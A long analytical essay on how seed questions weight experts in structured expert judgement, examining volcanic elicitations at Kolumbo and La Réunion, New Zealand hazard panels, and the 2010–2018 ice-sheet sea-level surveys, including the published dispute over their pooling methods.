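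The organisers marked a question about the sulphur dioxide that Hunga Tonga released in 2022 as "excluded for ambiguities". They did not explain further, but the wording has obvious problems. The question began with two figures for comparison: about 17 million tonnes of "gas and ash" ejected by Pinatubo in 1991, and 0.4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide put high into the atmosphere by Manaro Voui, in Vanuatu, in 2018. Seventeen million tonnes is a reasonable figure for Pinatubo's sulphur dioxide alone, but its ash weighed billions of tonnes. An expert who took the wording literally would have started from a false comparison. It was also unclear whether Hunga Tonga's "output" included gas that dissolved in the sea. Experts can lose marks on a question like this because of how they read it, rather than because of their judgement.

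The three seeds that the organisers added in Pisa are listed under petrology and geochemistry, the study of rocks and their chemistry. The organisers give no reason for them in the questionnaire, but the May set had nothing on the chemistry of rocks or crystals, a clear gap because the panel had to judge whether the next magma would be rhyolite, andesite or basalt. In Pisa the experts answered the target questions on magma type again, along with new ones about sulphur dioxide.

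The added questions are very close in subject to the targets. For one, the experts estimated how long crystals from an eruption of Santorini about 22,000 years ago had spent in the magma at depth. For another, they estimated the ratio between the scatter in silica and the scatter in potassium in 24 analyses of Kolumbo's pumice. For the last, they estimated how much the range of 520 silica measurements from Santorini narrowed when researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent, which is 13 values at each end.

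The answer to that last question depends on how extreme a few outliers in a database were. A petrologist might have excellent reasons to expect rhyolite from the next eruption but know nothing about those outliers. Estimating the height of the Hunga Tonga tsunami takes much the same thinking as estimating the height of a wave on Santorini, even though the tsunami happened on the other side of the world. Sorting seed questions by distance from the volcano, as the table does, can therefore mislead readers about how relevant they are. Three questions are also too few to test a specialism. Cooke and Goossens recommend at least ten.

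The experts also answered the seeds and targets under different conditions. *Workshops agendas, Kolumbo elicitation*, another of the paper's supporting files, sets aside 45 minutes for the seeds on the first morning, before any talks on Kolumbo's geology, gases or tsunamis. The experts answered the targets the following afternoon. This order kept the speakers from giving away the seed answers, but it meant the seeds tested what experts could estimate unaided, while their target answers drew on a day and a half of presentations and discussion. An expert who knew little about submarine volcanoes on Tuesday morning but learned quickly from colleagues would still have had a low score when answering Wednesday's questions.

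### What the weights changed

In *Mean and percentile values of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*, Bevilacqua and colleagues give the results with both equal and performance weights. The table below shows the medians for some targets, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Target | Equal weighting | Performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Magma erupted in 1650, km³ | 2.0 (0.7–4.8) | 2.5 (0.9–4.9) |
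| Next vent opens in the main crater, % | 71 (26–95) | 69 (18–93) |
| Eruption within 30 years, % | 0.68 (0.005–18) | 0.75 (0.009–14) |
| Next eruption, if within 30 years, is at least ten times larger than 1650, % | 0.6 (0–27) | 5.6 (0–27) |
| Gas current, if one forms, travels more than 7 km, % | 30 (4–63) | 17 (2–48) |
| Duration of the next eruption, days | 48 (0.7–1,050) | 10 (0.6–373) |

The seeds made little difference for most targets. The two medians differed by more than ten percentage points for only five of the 34 probabilities. But some of the exceptions would matter to a planner. Performance weighting multiplied the estimated probability of an eruption much larger than that of 1650 by about nine, and it nearly halved the estimated chance that a gas current would travel more than 7 km.

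The two methods agree on the chance of an eruption within 30 years, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The performance-weighted range runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 7. (*Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field* gives the lower end as 0.4 percent, which does not match the table of results.) Because the upper tail is so long, the median of 0.75 percent is well below the average, which is what someone calculating expected deaths would need. The average is about 3 percent if the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the published percentiles. None of the seed questions tested whether an expert can tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one.

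Nobody knows the true answers to the target questions, but some answers constrain others, which allows a limited check on the weights. The clearest case is the gas the volcano released in 1650. Leaving water aside, the experts had put hydrogen sulphide below 1 percent, and hydrogen chloride is usually a minor part of such gas, so carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide should make up nearly all of the rest. In *Extended commentary of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*, Bevilacqua and colleagues report that these two add up to 96 percent with equal weights but only about 82 percent with performance weights. (The means in their table of results give 95 and 88 percent.) They suspect some misunderstanding of the problem, "especially by the more highly-weighted experts". The panel answered the sulphur dioxide question in Pisa, at the workshop that had opened with the three extra seeds on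 geochemistry.

A second check uses the climax of the eruption. The volume of magma divided by the duration should be close to the average discharge rate, which the experts estimated separately. With equal weights, the median volume and duration imply a rate of about 27,000 cubic metres per second, and the experts' median estimate was 28,000. With performance weights, the implied rate is about 38,000 and the median estimate about 25,000. This is a weak test because medians need not fit together exactly, but the equally weighted answers are again more consistent.

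In another case, performance weighting did not resolve a contradiction in the experts' answers. They gave roughly an even chance that the next eruption would produce a current of volcanic gas, which they expected to be mostly carbon dioxide. But they gave only about a 13 percent chance (20 percent with performance weights) that a release of carbon dioxide would accompany the eruption. The commentary describes these as almost the same question. Scoring the experts on seed questions could not fix a target question that they understood in several ways.

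Three cases among 64 targets do not establish that the seeds picked the wrong people, but they are a reason not to assume that the choice was right.

Bevilacqua and colleagues also introduced a "Conformity Score", which ranks the targets by how far the experts agree. This ranking can show officials where knowledge is limited. But experts who rely on the same precedent may agree and all be wrong, and the commentary repeatedly notes how strongly the 1650 eruption influenced the panel's expectations of the next one.

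The project also produced material for better seeds, though apparently nobody used it that way. One target was the volume of magma the next eruption would produce if it came from outside the main volcano. Discussing it led the team to measure 19 of the small cones around Kolumbo, whose volumes averaged 0.24 km³ and ranged from 0.03 to 0.77 km³. The experts then answered the target again after seeing these figures, and the two weightings gave almost identical medians of 0.21 km³. If the organisers had asked the experts to estimate the cone volumes before the measurements were ready, they would have had domain predictions on the same quantity, in the same place, with answers due within months.

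### An imaginary eruption on La Réunion

Unlike Kolumbo, Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of La Réunion in the Indian Ocean, has erupted about twice a year since 1935, nearly always inside an uninhabited caldera. From the founding of its observatory in 1979 to April 2021, it erupted 81 times inside the caldera and twice outside. The observatory's staff know the usual eruptions extremely well but have almost no experience of one in a populated area.

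*Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise on that case. On 13 April 2021, 28 people in nine countries joined a video call. Half were permanent university staff. The others included observatory staff, doctoral students, three civil protection officers and a retired journalist who had covered the volcano for more than 30 years. The organisers placed an imaginary vent just uphill of La Plaine des Palmistes, a municipality of about 6,000 people.

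The experts received four bulletins in the observatory's usual format, one every 20 minutes, and answered three target questions on each. The first bulletin reported earthquakes and swelling ground beneath the town. The experts judged whether an eruption would follow within a week, whether it would come within six hours, and whether the vent would open near the summit. The second, set seven hours later, reported that fissures had opened among the houses. The experts estimated how long the main fissure would grow, how fast lava would come out and how long the eruption would last. By the third, scientists had located the front of the lava, and the experts estimated when it would cut the town in two, how wide it would be and how far the vent would throw rocks. The fourth was set 24 hours after the eruption began, and the experts judged how much longer it would continue, whether lava would reach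 the sea, and when it would arrive at Chemin Ceinture, a settlement downhill.

Before the first bulletin, the experts had 45 minutes to answer 16 seed questions without books or search engines. Fourteen were about the island's topography and population and the volcano's past eruptions. The other two were more general, about lava-producing eruptions and observing volcanoes by satellite. The experts had spent the previous day in presentations on the volcano, which gave them material to reason from without stating the answers directly. The seed and target questions were more alike than at Kolumbo, because both sets focused on the same volcano and the experts answered them with similar preparation and time pressure.

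Tadini and colleagues removed one of the two general questions after seeing the answers. The experts' ranges were scattered and far wider than on the other seeds, and the authors thought the question might be an extreme case too remote from Piton de la Fournaise. Dropping it markedly improved the group's score. The authors call such exclusions normal practice when a seed is grossly ambiguous or does not separate good experts from bad. But the exercise was itself about an extreme case, chosen because it was unlike anything the observatory had dealt with, so a seed that the experts struggled to answer because it was outside their experience may have been the most relevant one in the set.

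The experts' scores on the remaining 15 seeds differed sharply. The cut-off that maximised the combined score would have given weight to only two of the 28 experts. The organisers instead chose a cut-off of 1 percent, which left eight. Tadini and colleagues found that the combined distributions would have had different peaks and shapes without the two best performers, so the result depended heavily on which experts were available.

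The weights mattered most for the question of whether an eruption would begin within six hours. The scientists' answers clustered around 90 percent and the civil protection group's around 20 percent. The civil protection group had only four members, but their seed scores gave them a strong influence on the combined answer. It had a peak near each group's estimate, a median of 41 percent and a range from 6 to 90 percent. Seed questions about the island's terrain, towns and past eruptions may well favour people who plan evacuations there, while the target question required interpreting a swarm of earthquakes. The civil protection officers all had scientific training and long experience of crises, and they may have been right to be sceptical, but the topics of the seed questions don't indicate which group was better at interpreting the swarm.

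Knowledge of ordinary eruptions also helped experts do well on the seed questions, and they seem to have relied on it. Their median estimate of the imaginary eruption's duration was 29 days. The eruptions between 1998 and 2007, which the organisers had presented in the training, lasted 25 days on average, and all but one took place inside the caldera. Tadini and colleagues acknowledge that the 81 typical eruptions the local experts remembered may have conditioned their thinking. When the second bulletin placed the tremor beyond the edge of the observatory's standard map, one expert asked whether the map was wrong.

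### Could anyone check the answers?

Although the exercise ran in real time, it could not test whether experts' scores on the seed questions predicted their performance on the target questions, because the eruption was imaginary. The organisers' script did contain outcomes, such as lava flowing by the second bulletin, but scoring the experts against it would only have shown who was best at guessing the script.

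One of the experts' answers is inconsistent with the script. Their published median for the lava's arrival at Chemin Ceinture is 19 hours after the eruption began, but they answered 24 hours into the story, when the lava was still more than 3 km away. Tadini and colleagues took the early arrival to mean that the experts expected the flow to speed up. A simpler explanation is that many of them counted from the bulletin rather than from the start of the eruption. Their answer would then be close to the arrival time implied by the flow's earlier speed of 260 metres an hour. Experts with good seed scores can still misread an ambiguous question.

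A proper test was available on the same day. Piton de la Fournaise had begun a real eruption inside the caldera on 9 April, which lasted until 24 May, but none of the 12 targets concerned it. The organisers could have added a few questions about how long it would last or how much lava it would produce, then compared the answers with the seed scores six weeks later.

The volcano erupts so often that its observatory could repeat such a test many times. Tadini and colleagues recommend that observatories give experts the seed questions once or twice a year while a volcano is quiet, and keep the scores ready for a crisis. This would avoid the haste seen at Montserrat. If the same experts also forecast each new eruption, the observatory could find out within a few years whether those who score well on the seed questions make better forecasts. This would work only for eruptions inside the caldera,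 because those outside it, at two in 42 years, are too rare to provide enough cases.

Tadini and colleagues acknowledge that the experts gave their widest ranges on the questions that asked for probabilities, and that only three of the seeds required them to turn quantities into something like a probability. They would like new seeds that test how well people reason their way to the probability of a single event. They also suggest that experts imagine 100 or 1,000 very similar volcanoes and ask how many would behave in the way described. This may help experts state a probability consistently, but they still have to imagine how those volcanoes behave.

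### New Zealand and the work of writing seeds

Preparing the target questions for La Réunion took 12 months, partly because of the pandemic. Tadini and colleagues say that good seed questions are also not easy to design. Researchers in New Zealand had the same difficulty with three quite different hazards.

The first was seismic hazard in Canterbury, the region around Christchurch that suffered destructive earthquakes in 2010 and 2011. The panel answered 14 seed questions without the internet or a calculator. As at La Réunion, these conditions prevent people from looking up the answers and force them to estimate. They also take away the catalogues and statistical models that seismologists use to produce forecasts, and someone who is good at forecasting with those tools may be mediocre at mental arithmetic. Seismology does at least have long records of past earthquakes from which an organiser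 can draw questions.

Carbon storage offers much less material for seed questions. Companies inject carbon dioxide deep underground and need to know whether it will stay there for centuries, but the oldest large projects have run for only a few decades. A team that assessed these risks used seed questions to weight its experts, and remarked that deriving suitable ones "was research project in itself". Each question needs a relevant, precise and reliable result that the experts have not seen but can estimate by reasoning. In a young field, specialists already know most of the results that are relevant, precise and reliable.

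A small team working on White Island, an active volcano off New Zealand's North Island, was unsure which calibration questions to use. It wanted to forecast eruptions with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links hidden causes, such as rising magma, to the signs that instruments detect, with a probability for each link. The team started from a network other researchers had built for the Guadeloupe crisis of the 1970s, and wrote a questionnaire to get the probabilities from experts.

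A typical question in such a network is how likely gas emissions are to increase if magma is rising. To write a seed in that form, an organiser would need past cases in which magma was known to be rising, with a record of the gas each time. Scientists can seldom be sure what the magma was doing unless it reached the surface, so the usable cases are mostly eruptions and include few in which the magma rose and then stopped. The organiser can instead ask about things that instruments measure directly, such as the usual gas output of a well-monitored volcano, as one of the Kolumbo seeds did for Stromboli, in Italy. An expert who answers that seed well knows what volcanoes normally emit, but the network requires experts who can judge what a change in the gas means.

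## The ice-sheet surveys of 2010 and 2012

Glaciologists have much the same problem as the White Island team. They can measure how fast an ice sheet is losing ice, but a forecast depends on what a change in that rate means. Greenland and Antarctica hold about 99.5 percent of the world's glacier ice, enough to raise the sea by roughly 65 metres if all of it melted. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, report two surveys in which specialists judged how fast the ice sheets would be raising the sea in 2100. Aspinall, who had scored the scientists on Montserrat, again used the Classical Model, this time with four seed questions.

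### Eighteen years of measurements

Ice sheets lose some of their ice through surface melting, at a rate that depends mainly on air temperature, which climate models predict reasonably well. They lose the rest as discharge, when glaciers carry ice across the grounding line, where it begins to float. Discharge depends partly on the ocean's temperature and circulation, and it can change abruptly. Jakobshavn Isbrae, a glacier in Greenland, doubled its speed in the late 1990s. Neighbouring glaciers may also respond to the same conditions in very different ways.

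West Antarctica worries glaciologists most. Much of its ice rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. If warmer water thins the shelves, the ice sheet may cross a threshold beyond which its retreat is irreversible. Continent-wide measurements began only in 1992, so at the first survey the experts had 18 years of data, which included no such collapse. Models did not make up for the lack of data because, according to *Ice Sheet Dynamics SEJ Summary*, a short account of this work, they could not reproduce dramatic changes known from the geological record. *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015) notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left the dynamics of the large ice sheets out of the projections in its 2007 report.

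### Four questions from the survey itself

Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading experts in 2010, and 14 answered. Thirteen of them answered the same eleven main questions again in 2012, without looking back at their earlier replies. They gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, because the three ice sheets may behave differently.

The survey also included questions about the recent behaviour of the ice sheets, which had been measured. The four seeds came from the survey and seem to have been questions of this kind. In Cooke and Goossens's classification, such questions are domain retrodictions, which are closer to the targets than deaths and evacuation costs were on Montserrat. But four is fewer than half the recommended ten, and Bamber and Aspinall wanted more.

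The table shows the score an expert would get for various results on four seed questions. The last column replaces the chi-squared curve with an exact count of all the ways four answers can fall.

| Where the four true answers fell | Statistical accuracy | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All inside the 90 percent ranges, two on each side of the median | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| One outside, three inside on both sides of the median | 0.48 | 0.43 |
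| One outside at each end, one inside on each side of the median | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| All inside, but all on the same side of the median | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Two outside at the same end, one inside on each side of the median | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| All outside, two at each end | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

An expert who misses two of the four answers, one above their range and one below, still scores 0.25. The best possible score is 0.84, only about three times as high, and information scores can differ by nearly the same factor. An expert who missed two answers could therefore get almost as much weight as one who caught all four, just by giving much narrower ranges. With twelve seeds and the same share of misses, the score would be 0.007.

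The approximation also gives nearly the same score to an expert whose ranges contained every true answer but whose estimates tended to err in one direction, and an expert whose ranges missed two answers at the same end. Under the exact calculation, the second result is a third as likely as the first to arise by chance.

Four seeds can expose gross overconfidence, since an expert who misses three of them scores about 0.01 at best. But many overconfident experts will get through. Someone whose 90 percent ranges catch only half of all true answers has a 31 percent chance of missing no more than one of the four seeds. An expert whose probabilities are exactly right can also score badly, since there is a one in eight chance that all four answers will fall on the same side of the expert's medians, which gives a score of 0.1 or less.

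These figures assume that the seed questions are independent, but questions about recent ice loss may not be. An expert who thinks the ice is disappearing faster than the measurements show will probably err in the same direction on several of them, and the score would then count one mistaken belief several times.

### What the weights changed

De Vries and van de Wal (2016) took the experts' weights from the survey's supplement and reported, in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, that only five of the 13 experts received more than a negligible weight. Some experts received no weight.

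The choice of weighting had a large effect on the Greenland estimates. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, converted the experts' 2012 answers into total sea-level rise from Greenland by 2100. The experts' individual 95th percentiles ranged from 15 to 120 cm. The combined 95th percentile was about 80 cm with equal weighting, about 60 cm with weights based on the experts' ratings of themselves, and about 30 cm with performance weighting. Because of the four seed questions, a coastal engineer planning for the 95th percentile would allow for about half a metre less from Greenland alone than under equal weighting.

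For Antarctica, the very high estimates remained under the same weights. These are the performance-weighted results from 2012, in millimetres of sea-level rise a year by 2100.

| Ice sheet | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 0.7 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| West Antarctica | 0.2 | 1.6 | 16.9 |
| East Antarctica | −0.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 |

The two Antarctic upper limits are far above what most of the panel gave. De Vries and van de Wal attribute them to a few experts who gave very high estimates and also had fairly high weights. The upper limit for West Antarctica had been 10.5 mm a year in 2010, and Bamber and Aspinall interpret the increase as a sign of a growing view that the ice sheet could become unstable this century. With so few experts heavily weighted, one or two of them alone may have produced the increase.

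The weights also changed the answer to whether the speed-up in ice loss over roughly the previous decade was a long-term trend or natural variability, which Bamber and Aspinall call one of the most important questions in the field. Equal weighting gave a probability of about 60 percent for a trend in both surveys. Performance weighting gave 34 percent in 2010 and 50 percent in 2012. In the first survey, the choice of weights therefore determined whether a trend came out as more likely than not.

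The seed questions probably could not settle this disagreement. Two glaciologists can know exactly how much ice Greenland lost in a given year and still disagree about why, because the measurement fits both explanations and 18 years was too short to tell them apart.

The jump from 34 to 50 percent is also odd, because the panel's unweighted opinion barely moved. Either the highly weighted experts changed their minds while others moved the opposite way, or the weights changed between the surveys. Bamber and Aspinall reasonably take the results to mean that the experts were exceedingly uncertain, though a reader who saw only the 34 percent would have taken it for a finding.

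### From yearly rates to a total

Bamber and Aspinall's main result was a median ice-sheet contribution to sea level rise of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 84 cm. The experts had estimated each ice sheet's yearly rate in 2100, not this total, and much of de Vries and van de Wal's criticism concerns the steps used to get from those rates to the total.

The analysts fitted a curve to the three pooled percentiles for each ice sheet, drew 10,000 values from each curve and added the values across the ice sheets. They assumed that Greenland and West Antarctica would tend to lose ice together (a correlation of 0.7) and that East Antarctica would tend slightly the other way. They also assumed that the total rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. If the rate reaches the median estimate of 5.4 mm a year in 2100, it averages 3.15 mm a year over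 90 years, which comes to roughly the published 29 cm.

The curves were lognormal, with a long upper tail and a fixed minimum. East Antarctica might gain ice, so its minimum has to be below zero, but the experts had not said how far below. De Vries and van de Wal found that the choice of minimum had little effect on the median but a large effect on the high end. When they chose each minimum so that the curve passed exactly through all three percentiles, the 95th percentile of the total rose from 84 to 117 cm. With a minimum of −3 mm a year for every ice sheet, it was 70 cm. They conclude that a 95th percentile anywhere from 70 to 120 cm is consistent with what the experts said.

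Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, reply that their software could handle negative values and did not require them to set the minimum. That explains how they got 84 cm, but the software's default is still a choice, and no expert on the panel made it. They accept that other curves were possible and that the matter should be re-examined.

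The seeds did not cause this problem, which would have arisen even with equal weights or forty excellent seed questions. De Vries and van de Wal point out that the organisers could also have asked the experts for the total rise directly. That one extra question would have given them a check on the whole reconstruction.

### Averaging the experts

De Vries and van de Wal also complained that a single pooled distribution hides how much the experts disagreed. Their alternative treats all 13 experts equally. For each ice sheet, they described the spread of the experts' low, middle and high estimates and drew a set of three from it. They then calculated the total rise these sets implied, and repeated the draws and calculation 10,000 times. The typical 95th percentile was 53 cm, and half of the results were between 38 and 77 cm. The typical median was 35 cm, a little higher than in the original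 study.

De Vries and van de Wal removed the seeds and changed the method of pooling at the same time, so the drop from 84 to 53 cm may not be due to removing the seeds alone. Bamber and colleagues object strongly to the new method. They argue that it amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, whereas the Classical Model averages their probabilities.

Averaging the experts' percentiles can let one expert's confident low estimate largely offset another's high one, as the Greenland figures show. Suppose the panel had consisted only of the two most extreme experts, with 95th percentiles of 15 and 120 cm. The average of those two numbers is about 68 cm. If the analyst averages the probabilities instead, the first expert contributes almost nothing at high levels, so the combined 95th percentile is roughly the level that the second expert gives a 10 percent chance of exceeding. That level is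 below 120 cm but may well be above 68 cm.

Bamber and colleagues also tested the two approaches on the seeds from 33 panels held since 2006. The averaged percentiles were so poorly calibrated that a statistical test would reject them at the 5 percent level in 18 panels and at the 0.1 percent level in nine. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, reports that the averaged percentiles had the best combined score in only four of the 33.

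This part of the reply is convincing if the aim is to give a decision-maker a single distribution. De Vries and van de Wal answer that they mainly wanted to show the range of opinion, and they concede that "consensus distribution" was a poor name. Their 53 cm is best understood as a typical expert's high-end estimate. The 84 cm is the high end for a reader who does not know which of the weighted experts is right.

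No one in the exchange says what the estimate would have been if Bamber and Aspinall had used equal weights and changed nothing else. Cooke's numbers suggest at least about 80 cm, because equal weighting puts the 95th percentile for Greenland alone at about that level. The fall to 53 cm therefore probably came from the pooling, and the seed questions may even have lowered the original estimate.

The same distinction may explain why De Vries and van de Wal could not reproduce the published averages from the experts' answers, even with equal weights. They suspected an error in the tables. They had expected the equally weighted results to be simple means of the experts' percentiles, but in the Classical Model such results usually aren't. That is a reason to expect a mismatch even if the tables are correct, though it doesn't rule out an error.

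### Five experts out of thirteen

Only one of the criticisms concerns the seeds. De Vries and van de Wal consider five a small number of experts to be left after the scoring, and note that if only one had been left, the paper would essentially have reported that person's view. They do not dispute the Classical Model in general. In 2015 they had written that the weights took account of the experts' ratings of their own expertise. Bamber and colleagues corrected them, explaining that the survey had collected these ratings but the analysts had not used them.

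The supplement reports that the experts' self-rated expertise on the seed questions was uncorrelated with their weights. Supporters of scoring can take this as proof that confidence is a poor guide and that organisers need a test, but a test that depended mostly on luck would produce the same result. With only four seed questions, it is difficult to tell these explanations apart.

Bamber and colleagues defend the weights by comparing experts with climate models. Modellers already give less weight to models that fail to reproduce past temperatures, and where measurements cannot test the models, they write, "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties". They also cite a study of 62 panels in which performance weighting usually did better than equal weighting on seed questions that the analysts had held back. That study is evidence for scoring experts in general, but it doesn't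 show that four questions were enough to choose five people out of 13, and Bamber and colleagues do not discuss the number of questions in their reply.

The ice-sheet results in the reply may not come from those four seeds. One of its charts covers up to 8°C of warming by 2200, while the 2013 article reports results for fixed warming of 2 and 4°C by 2100. *Ice Sheet Dynamics SEJ Summary* also describes the first study as a European panel and the second as one with American and European members, which does not fit a repeat survey of the same people. Bamber and colleagues seem to have used a follow-on panel with its own questions, so good scores there would be weak evidence about the weights in the original surveys.

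Cooke's comparison of the 33 panels contains a more direct argument for a longer test. The statistical accuracy of performance weighting tended to improve with more seeds, while that of equal weighting stayed about the same. The organisers of the next ice-sheet panel, in 2018, wrote 16 seeds, according to *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues.

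## The ice-sheet workshops of 2018

Sixteen seed questions separate good calibration from bad far more reliably than the four used in 2010 and 2012. If half the true answers fall outside an expert's ranges, equally often above and below, the expert's calibration score is about 0.001 with sixteen seeds, compared with 0.25 with four. But the target questions had also become harder, because they extended to 2300 instead of 2100.

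Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 13 experts in Washington in January 2018 and nine near London that February for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). The experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for three processes: accumulation (the snowfall that adds ice), surface runoff (the meltwater that drains away) and discharge. They judged each process for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under two temperature paths that level off in 2100 at 2°C and 5°C above the pre-industrial average. These combinations made 72 target questions.

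The experts also judged how far the processes depend on each other. They were typically asked, for example, how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed their 95th percentile for it if discharge had already exceeded theirs for discharge. The answer would be 5 percent if the two were unrelated, but if the same warming drives both, it is higher, and so is the chance of a very large total.

The main results are below, in centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets since 2000.

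| Year | Median at 2°C | 90 percent range at 2°C | Median at 5°C | 90 percent range at 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 1 to 27 | 12 | 1 to 38 |
| 2100 | 26 | 3 to 81 | 51 | 7 to 178 |
| 2200 | 72 | 5 to 231 | 130 | 5 to 750 |
| 2300 | 120 | 0 to 426 | 225 | 14 to 988 |

The experts could discuss the questions but answered them privately. Answering took about six to eight hours. On the second day they saw provisional combined results and could revise their answers, though few did.

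Some experts misread the targets. According to the supplement by Bamber and colleagues, the analysts left out one expert who had understood the three processes differently and another who had misinterpreted the baseline. Four more gave the total discharge of ice, including ice below the waterline that already displaces seawater. One of these four had a high seed score and a large weight, so the analysts corrected that expert's Antarctic figures with an ice-sheet model. As on La Réunion, an expert who scored well on the seed questions still misunderstood a target.

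### What the seeds could cover

Before the workshops, the experts received a briefing note saying that seed questions should preferably concern measurements due in the near future, but could also involve "unfamiliar intersections of past data or literature". Its example was the question about Iceland's glaciers, which came from Bamber and Aspinall's earlier work and so may not have been among the 16. Unfamiliar combinations are meant to make experts reason towards an answer from published figures that they may know but have not put together before.

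*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes the 16 seeds as glaciology questions with ascertainable values. The supplement identifies them only by number and refers readers to a data deposit at the University of Bristol for the questions. Its tables therefore don't show whether a high-scoring expert did well on Greenland or Antarctica, or on snowfall or discharge.

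A seed question needs a known true answer, which limits what the 16 could have been about. Satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years. The table compares what the organisers could have taken from measurements with what the target questions required.

| Target | Possible material for seeds | What no measurement could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Snowfall in particular regions and years | Snowfall in a world 5°C warmer |
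| Runoff | Greenland's melt in unusually warm summers | Melt after centuries in which the surface has sunk and darkened |
| Discharge | Speed and retreat of individual glaciers | Retreat across whole basins, or the failure of tall ice cliffs |
| Dependence | Joint records of two processes | Whether their extremes coincide over centuries |

Greenland runoff has the closest counterparts among possible seed questions, yet the experts were very unsure about it. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, report a 90 percent range from almost 0 to 36 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 at 2°C of warming. They found this surprising because scientists consider surface melting fairly well understood. But they also cite a comparison in which models given the same climate data differed threefold on runoff between 1980 and 2012. Seed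 questions about past runoff would at least have tested whether the experts allowed for disagreement that large.

Ice-cliff instability had no counterpart. In this hypothesis, meltwater from warm summers fills the crevasses of a floating ice shelf and breaks it up, leaving a cliff where the ice meets the sea. A cliff above a certain height collapses under its own weight and exposes another behind it, so the retreat sustains itself. Adding this process to a model can greatly increase the predicted ice loss from Antarctica. Glaciologists dispute whether it contributed to high sea levels in the past and whether it matters for the present ice sheet. An organiser could ask about the height of a particular cliff or how fast icebergs break from it, but an expert could answer both exactly and still be wrong about whether the retreat would continue across a basin.

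Evidence from the distant past comes closer. Bamber and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that about 14,500 years ago the sea rose by 2 to 4 cm a year for several centuries, which must have involved unstable ice. That figure would make a poor seed because specialists already know it and its range is too wide to settle which expert was right. A better seed would use a record of ancient sea level from a particular coast that researchers had dated but not yet published. It would still concern the effects of a collapse rather than its mechanism, but it would test whether experts allow for changes much larger than those of the satellite era.

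The seeds also did not test the judgements about dependence, because the Classical Model scores only the percentiles an expert gives for single quantities. These judgements had large effects, raising the 95th percentile for 2300 at 5°C from 823 to 966 cm (before the analysts added the baseline rate of ice loss, 0.76 mm a year). In 25 years of data, only about one year falls in the most extreme 5 percent, so even a perfect record of both processes could hardly show whether their extremes occur together.

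The organisers could have asked the experts in early 2018 to predict ice losses over the next two years. In 2019 Greenland lost more than twice as much ice as in an average year between 2003 and 2018, mainly through exceptional runoff, so the answers would have shown which experts had allowed for a year outside previous experience. The organisers would have had to delay their results until 2020, but that is a short delay for projections that run to 2300.

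### Experts and climate models

Bamber and colleagues again defend the weights by comparing experts with climate models. Modellers can weight a climate model by how well it reproduces, for example, regional air temperatures over the twentieth century.

The comparison works well when the future differs from the past only in degree. A model that reproduces the twentieth century's warming for the right reasons contains equations for how greenhouse gases trap heat, and these equations still apply as concentrations rise.

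An ice sheet may also have a threshold. Suppose that its yearly contribution to sea level depends on the warming T as follows:

rate = aT, when T is at or below the threshold T\*;

rate = aT + b(T − T\*), when T is above it.

Measurements made below the threshold can be used to estimate a, but they contain no information about b or T\*. Two experts might both put a at 1 mm a year per degree, while the first believes there is no threshold and the second places it at 2°C, with b equal to 10. Both would expect 1 mm a year at 1°C of warming, and they would get the same score on every seed question from that period. At 5°C, the first would expect 5 mm a year and the second 35 mm.

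The problem is worse in practice because no two experts score exactly the same. If the first expert's ranges for past snowfall are slightly better, that expert's belief that there is no threshold may receive several times the weight of the other expert's belief, even though nothing in the seed questions supported one over the other.

Ice-sheet models have already failed in this way. In the 1990s satellites detected fast changes in Greenland and in the part of West Antarctica that drains into the Amundsen Sea, and no model available at the time reproduced them. A modeller who had weighted those models by how well they matched earlier, slower behaviour would have had no warning of these changes.

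Seeds can still be useful when an ice sheet has a threshold. According to the supplement to the 2022 paper by Bamber and colleagues, parts of West Antarctica may already be in irreversible retreat. If so, recent measurements there come from ice that has crossed its threshold, and seeds about those glaciers would be much more relevant than seeds about snowfall. The supplement also gives an estimated threshold for Greenland of 0.8 to 3.2°C of warming, with 1.6°C most likely, though scientists disagree about whether the whole ice sheet would then disappear.

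Unlike models, experts can also consider an ancient collapse or a mechanism nobody has managed to simulate, and widen their ranges accordingly. *Interpretation and Analysis of Projected Ice Sheet Contributions* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2020) recommends structured expert judgement for "tipping elements" in the Earth's climate, as well as for earthquakes, eruptions and pandemics. Experts' ability to consider what models leave out is a good reason to ask them, but it does not justify weighting them by their answers about measured ice.

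Eighteen of the panel's 22 experts attributed Greenland's recent ice losses largely or entirely to outside forces such as the warming climate. They disagreed more about West Antarctica, where seven mostly blamed outside forces, seven mostly blamed natural variability, and eight gave the two equal weight. The cause matters a great deal for a forecast, because natural variability may reverse and a response to warming probably won't. But as in the earlier surveys, seed questions about the amount of ice lost could not test these views.

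### The experts' scores

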